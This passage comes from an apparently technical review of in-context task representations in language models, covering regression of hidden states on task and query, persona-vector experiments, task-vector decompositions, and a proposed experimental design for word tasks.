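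A few coordinates with very large variance could produce this result, because they would dominate both the task means and the differences between unrelated texts. *Everyone Was Right* divides each coordinate by its standard deviation before splitting the variance, to stop such coordinates from dominating. Repeating the Gemma measurement with that step would show whether these coordinates are responsible. The prose baseline also needs more data, since its 60 prompts are only four sentences repeated.

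Gemma has a usable task representation despite its high prose baseline. Its coefficients identify the right task as reliably as those of the other models, and *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* restored tasks in the same model by copying hidden states into prompts without demonstrations. The high baseline does mean that a large R² in Gemma is weak evidence of a task.

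### Personas as tasks

In a second experiment, Yan and colleagues treated a persona as the task, adapting a 2025 study by Bigelow and colleagues. Each prompt lists first-person statements by one persona and ends with "Another statement about myself:". They used psychopathy, interest in science and agreeableness, the three most distinct of five personas. They computed a vector for each persona by averaging the final hidden state over three prompts of 128 statements. They then expressed the hidden states of new prompts as a mixture of the three vectors, with coefficients that sum to one but may be negative.

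The table shows the results for psychopathy prompts at layer 6 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over three sequences.

| Statements | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on psychopathy | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Projection R² | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.72 |

The method largely determines the values at both ends of this curve, 1/3 and close to 1, as it did in the Markov-chain comparison with the exact posterior. The evidence therefore comes from the steady rise between them.

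This rise is much slower than Bayesian updating would suggest. After one statement, the coefficient on psychopathy is 0.40 and the other two average 0.30, which gives odds of about 1.33 to 1 for psychopathy over each alternative. If sixteen statements were independent and equally informative, those odds would rise to about 100 to 1 and the probability of psychopathy to 0.98, but the coefficient after sixteen is 0.60. The comparison is rough, because statements differ in how much they reveal and there are only three sequences, but the coefficients resemble a posterior only in that they increase with evidence.

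Yan and colleagues also tested 32-statement prompts that mixed statements from the psychopathy and science personas. The coefficient on psychopathy rose almost linearly with the proportion of psychopathy statements, with a correlation of 0.985. The representation is therefore graded, but a running average of the statements' content would produce the same linear pattern. The result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raises the same doubt, because the coefficient reached 0.955 at layer 1, where the persona vector may largely reflect the statements' vocabulary.

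The role of the late layers is clearest in another version of the experiment, where each demonstration is a question about whether the persona would make a given statement, followed by a yes or no answer. The prompt ends with the same question about a new statement. As the number of psychopathy demonstrations grows, the hidden states for twelve new statements converge on a single point at layer 12 of the Llama model. At layer 32, the last layer, the statements that the persona would reject separate from the rest along the direction of the upcoming answer.

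The correct answer depends jointly on the persona and the statement, because one persona would accept a statement that another rejects. The split at layer 32 is thus the kind of interaction that grows in the late layers of the Markov-chain model. Its size is unknown, but the existing data are enough to measure it, because the researchers tested every statement under all five personas.

### What other methods extract

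The projections all use the hidden state at the end of the prompt. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* compares hidden states at several positions in Gemma 3 models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Linear decoders could use hidden states from tokens throughout the prompt to identify which of 14 tasks it contained. But when the researchers copied the hidden states into prompts without demonstrations, only those from the colon just before an answer reliably restored the task. An encoding regression at an earlier token could therefore find a task effect that contributes little to performing the task.

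Two of the 14 tasks required the model to count the colours or the fruits in a list of three words. On these tasks, even states copied at the right colon recovered less than half of the accuracy that 32 demonstrations gave. The model may spread its computation over several tokens here, and if so, a regression at one position would miss most of it.

The results also depend on how the task vector is defined. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) subtracts the mean hidden state without demonstrations from the mean with demonstrations. The resulting vector is nearly orthogonal to the uncentred task vector of Hendel and colleagues. The two may still capture the same information about the task, because only the first leaves out what all prompts share. It would be more informative to compare them after centring both across several tasks.

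Prompts with conflicting demonstrations cause a problem for simplex coefficients. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) asked four models to infer an arithmetic operation from examples and then corrupted one example. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 percentage points across this task and a second one, and it fell even when there were seven correct examples and only one wrong one. When the corruption changed Qwen3-4B's answer from right to wrong, the new answer followed the corrupted example's rule in 81 per cent of cases. An ideal learner that allowed for occasional errors would follow the rule that most of the examples support.

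Linear probes detected both rules in the intermediate layers. Jiao and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix directly to each layer's hidden state to see when the model commits to a prediction. Strong confidence in either rule appeared only in the late layers. Coefficients that must sum to one cannot show that a hidden state contains two rules at full strength, because more weight on one rule means less on the other. Analysts studying conflicting prompts should therefore fit the coefficients without that constraint.

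*Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (Horiba, Cho and Yakoh, 2026) splits a single task vector into parts according to their relation to the output. The task vector is the average change in the final hidden state when an instruction or demonstrations precede a query. The paper studies classification tasks with two to four labels, each of which has a row in the unembedding matrix. The sum of these rows gives a recognition direction, which raises the scores of all the labels relative to other words. One label's row minus the average of the others gives a learning direction, which raises that label's score relative to the other labels. Regularized least squares measures how much of the task vector lies along each direction, and the rest is a residual.

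They then searched for better weights on the two components and added the reweighted vector to prompts that contained only the query. For movie reviews in Llama 3.2 1B, this raised accuracy on new examples from 11.2 to 79.6 per cent when the vector came from an instruction, but only from 80.4 to 82.8 per cent when it came from demonstrations. Guessing between two labels would score about 50 per cent, so at 11.2 per cent the model must usually have answered with a word that was neither label. Most of the instruction vector's gain probably came from making the model answer with one of the labels.

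The learning component is harder to interpret. The learning directions of all the labels sum to zero, so they cancel when averaged over queries if the labels are equally common and contribute equally. Any remainder reflects a preference for particular labels. A fixed vector also cannot distinguish a positive review from a negative one, so the query's own hidden state has to supply that information. This may be why high accuracy often went with a small weight on the learning component.

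*Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) finds a similar division in a model that answers questions about images, using two trained vectors. With the first vector alone, the share of prompts for which the correct answer was the most likely of the possible answers rose by 10 to 14 percentage points. Without the second vector, the model still seldom produced the correct answer, because its most likely next token was usually not an answer.

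These methods show how a vector affects the output, whereas the regression measures how much of the variation among hidden states the task explains. The methods also depend on output directions, so if later layers have yet to translate part of the task vector in the middle layers into output, that part would fall into Horiba and colleagues' residual.

### Why the full logits cannot serve as predictors

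The logits are a matrix U times the final hidden state after normalization, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) sets out. Call that normalized state n, so that ℓ = Un. In the Markov-chain model, U has 6 rows and 128 columns, and the logits describe at most six of the 128 dimensions. In Llama 3.1 8B, U has 128,256 rows and 4,096 columns. As long as its columns are linearly independent, the logits determine the state exactly:

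n = (UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀℓ.

For example, if a hidden state is (x, y) and three tokens have rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in U, their logits are x, y and x + y. The first two logits are the coordinates of the hidden state.

A regression of the normalized last state on the full logits therefore has an R² of 1, whatever that state contains. This leaves no variance for task and token to explain, so their partial R² is undefined (0/0). In the small model, the earlier result that U W_task = 0 at the last layer allowed the task coefficients to vary in up to about 122 dimensions. When U has independent columns, the same equation forces every task coefficient to be zero. Before normalization, the hidden state also has a length that varies between prompts, so the logits reproduce the state only almost exactly.

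Using log-probabilities instead of logits would not help, because the conversion subtracts the same number from every logit, which removes at most one dimension. Earlier layers have a related problem because the logits provide 4,096 dimensions of predictors. The formula for chance R² implies that, with fewer than 4,096 prompts, even 4,096 random predictors would fit any hidden state perfectly.

### Smaller substitutes for the logits

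One way to reduce the number of logits is to keep only those of the candidate answers. This suits classification, where every prompt has the same few labels. In word tasks the answers change with the query, so the analyst could use one column per task, containing the logit of that task's answer. For the query "cold", the English-to-French column would contain the logit of "froid", and the antonym column would contain the logit of "hot".

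These columns do not identify the specific answer, since "froid" and "rapide" both belong to the French column. They can therefore explain little of the interaction if it consists of specific answers. When the model performs well, they also nearly duplicate the task label, because the French column has high values in French prompts and low values in the others. The task's unique share would then be small at every layer, as in the dice experiment, no matter how large the task component is.

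Principal components keep the few directions in which the logits vary most. This avoids choosing candidate words, but the largest differences may be between French and English output or between confident and uncertain predictions. The components could then capture the task and miss the smaller differences between individual answers. At the last layer the method is also circular, because the analyst has selected projections of the hidden state for their large variance. Estimating the components from separate prompts prevents overfitting but does not remove this circularity.

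Ridge regression would keep all the logits, but the task's share would depend on the penalty. If the penalty applies only to the logits, a very weak penalty lets them reproduce the last hidden state, which leaves nothing for the task to explain. A very strong penalty gives the task the same share as a regression without logits, and penalties in between can give almost any share between these two. Choosing the penalty that predicts hidden states best on new prompts does not solve this, because with enough prompts a weak penalty will usually predict best at the last layer.

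A better substitute is the correct answer, which the analyst knows from the word list. For "cold" in a French prompt, the predictor would be the row of U for the first token of "froid". Reducing these rows to a few principal components limits the number of columns but loses some detail. As with the true log-probabilities in the Markov-chain experiment, the analyst should include only the part of these columns that task and query do not predict, and compare the gain in R² with the gain from random columns.

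This substitute assumes that a hidden state represents an answer along that answer's output direction, which is doubtful before the late layers. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, studied classification in seven models of 2 to 70 billion parameters. In the early layers, a classifier quickly got better at separating queries with different labels. The differences between those queries lined up with the labels' output directions only in later layers. The model could therefore have found the answer by the middle layers even if the gain there is small.

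### A design for word tasks

Every query word should appear under every task so that the effects of task and query can be estimated separately. Adjectives such as "cold" and "fast" work for English to French, English to Spanish, antonyms and synonyms. Sixty such words and four tasks give 240 combinations, and the differences among their means have 239 degrees of freedom: 3 for the task, 59 for the query and 177 for the interaction. Using the same words for every task limits which words can be included, since most nouns have no antonym.

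The hidden state should come from the colon after the query, where *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* found transferable representations. The current token is then the same in every prompt, so the query word replaces the token encoding in the regression. Prompts should be aligned at that colon, because French answers may take more tokens than English ones, which would shift its position.

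Each combination needs several prompts with different demonstrations, because otherwise the effects of particular demonstrations look like an interaction. Suppose the true interaction is 5 per cent of the variance and demonstrations cause another 40 per cent within combinations. With two prompts per combination, noise in the means adds about 0.40/2 × 177/240, or 15 per cent of the variance, to the estimated interaction, making it appear four times its true size. With ten prompts per combination, or 2,400 across all 240 combinations, noise adds only 3 per cent. The analyst can estimate this remaining noise from the variance within combinations and subtract it.

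Each prompt should have its own demonstrations. If all sixty queries of a task shared one set, the estimated task effect would include the peculiarities of that set. The demonstrations and queries should not share words. Because "cold" and "hot" are each the answer to the other, both should go in the demonstrations or both in the queries. To test task vectors on new words, the analyst should also split the queries in half, estimate the vectors from one half, and measure the fit on the other.

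It is safer to choose tasks that the model performs well and keep all their prompts than to keep only the prompts it answers correctly. The answer is a consequence of the hidden state, so selecting prompts by correctness can distort the task effect in the same way as controlling for the logits.

Three baselines would help interpret the result. Altered tasks with the same queries show how much of the fit comes from the query words. Several dozen distinct prose sentences that end in a colon show whether the task vectors capture variation in unrelated text, as they do in Gemma. Demonstrations with shuffled answers keep the same French words but break the link between each word and its translation, which separates information about the output language from information about the task. Reporting every result before and after rescaling the coordinates would show whether a few coordinates dominate.

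The interaction share at each layer would indicate whether one task vector can work for all queries. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) cites a proof that additive task vectors can only produce predictors of rank one, roughly meaning that the output depends on a single linear feature of the input. It also describes newer methods that compute a different vector for each input. A large interaction in the middle layers would favour these methods over a fixed vector, which would probably be adequate there if the interaction were small.
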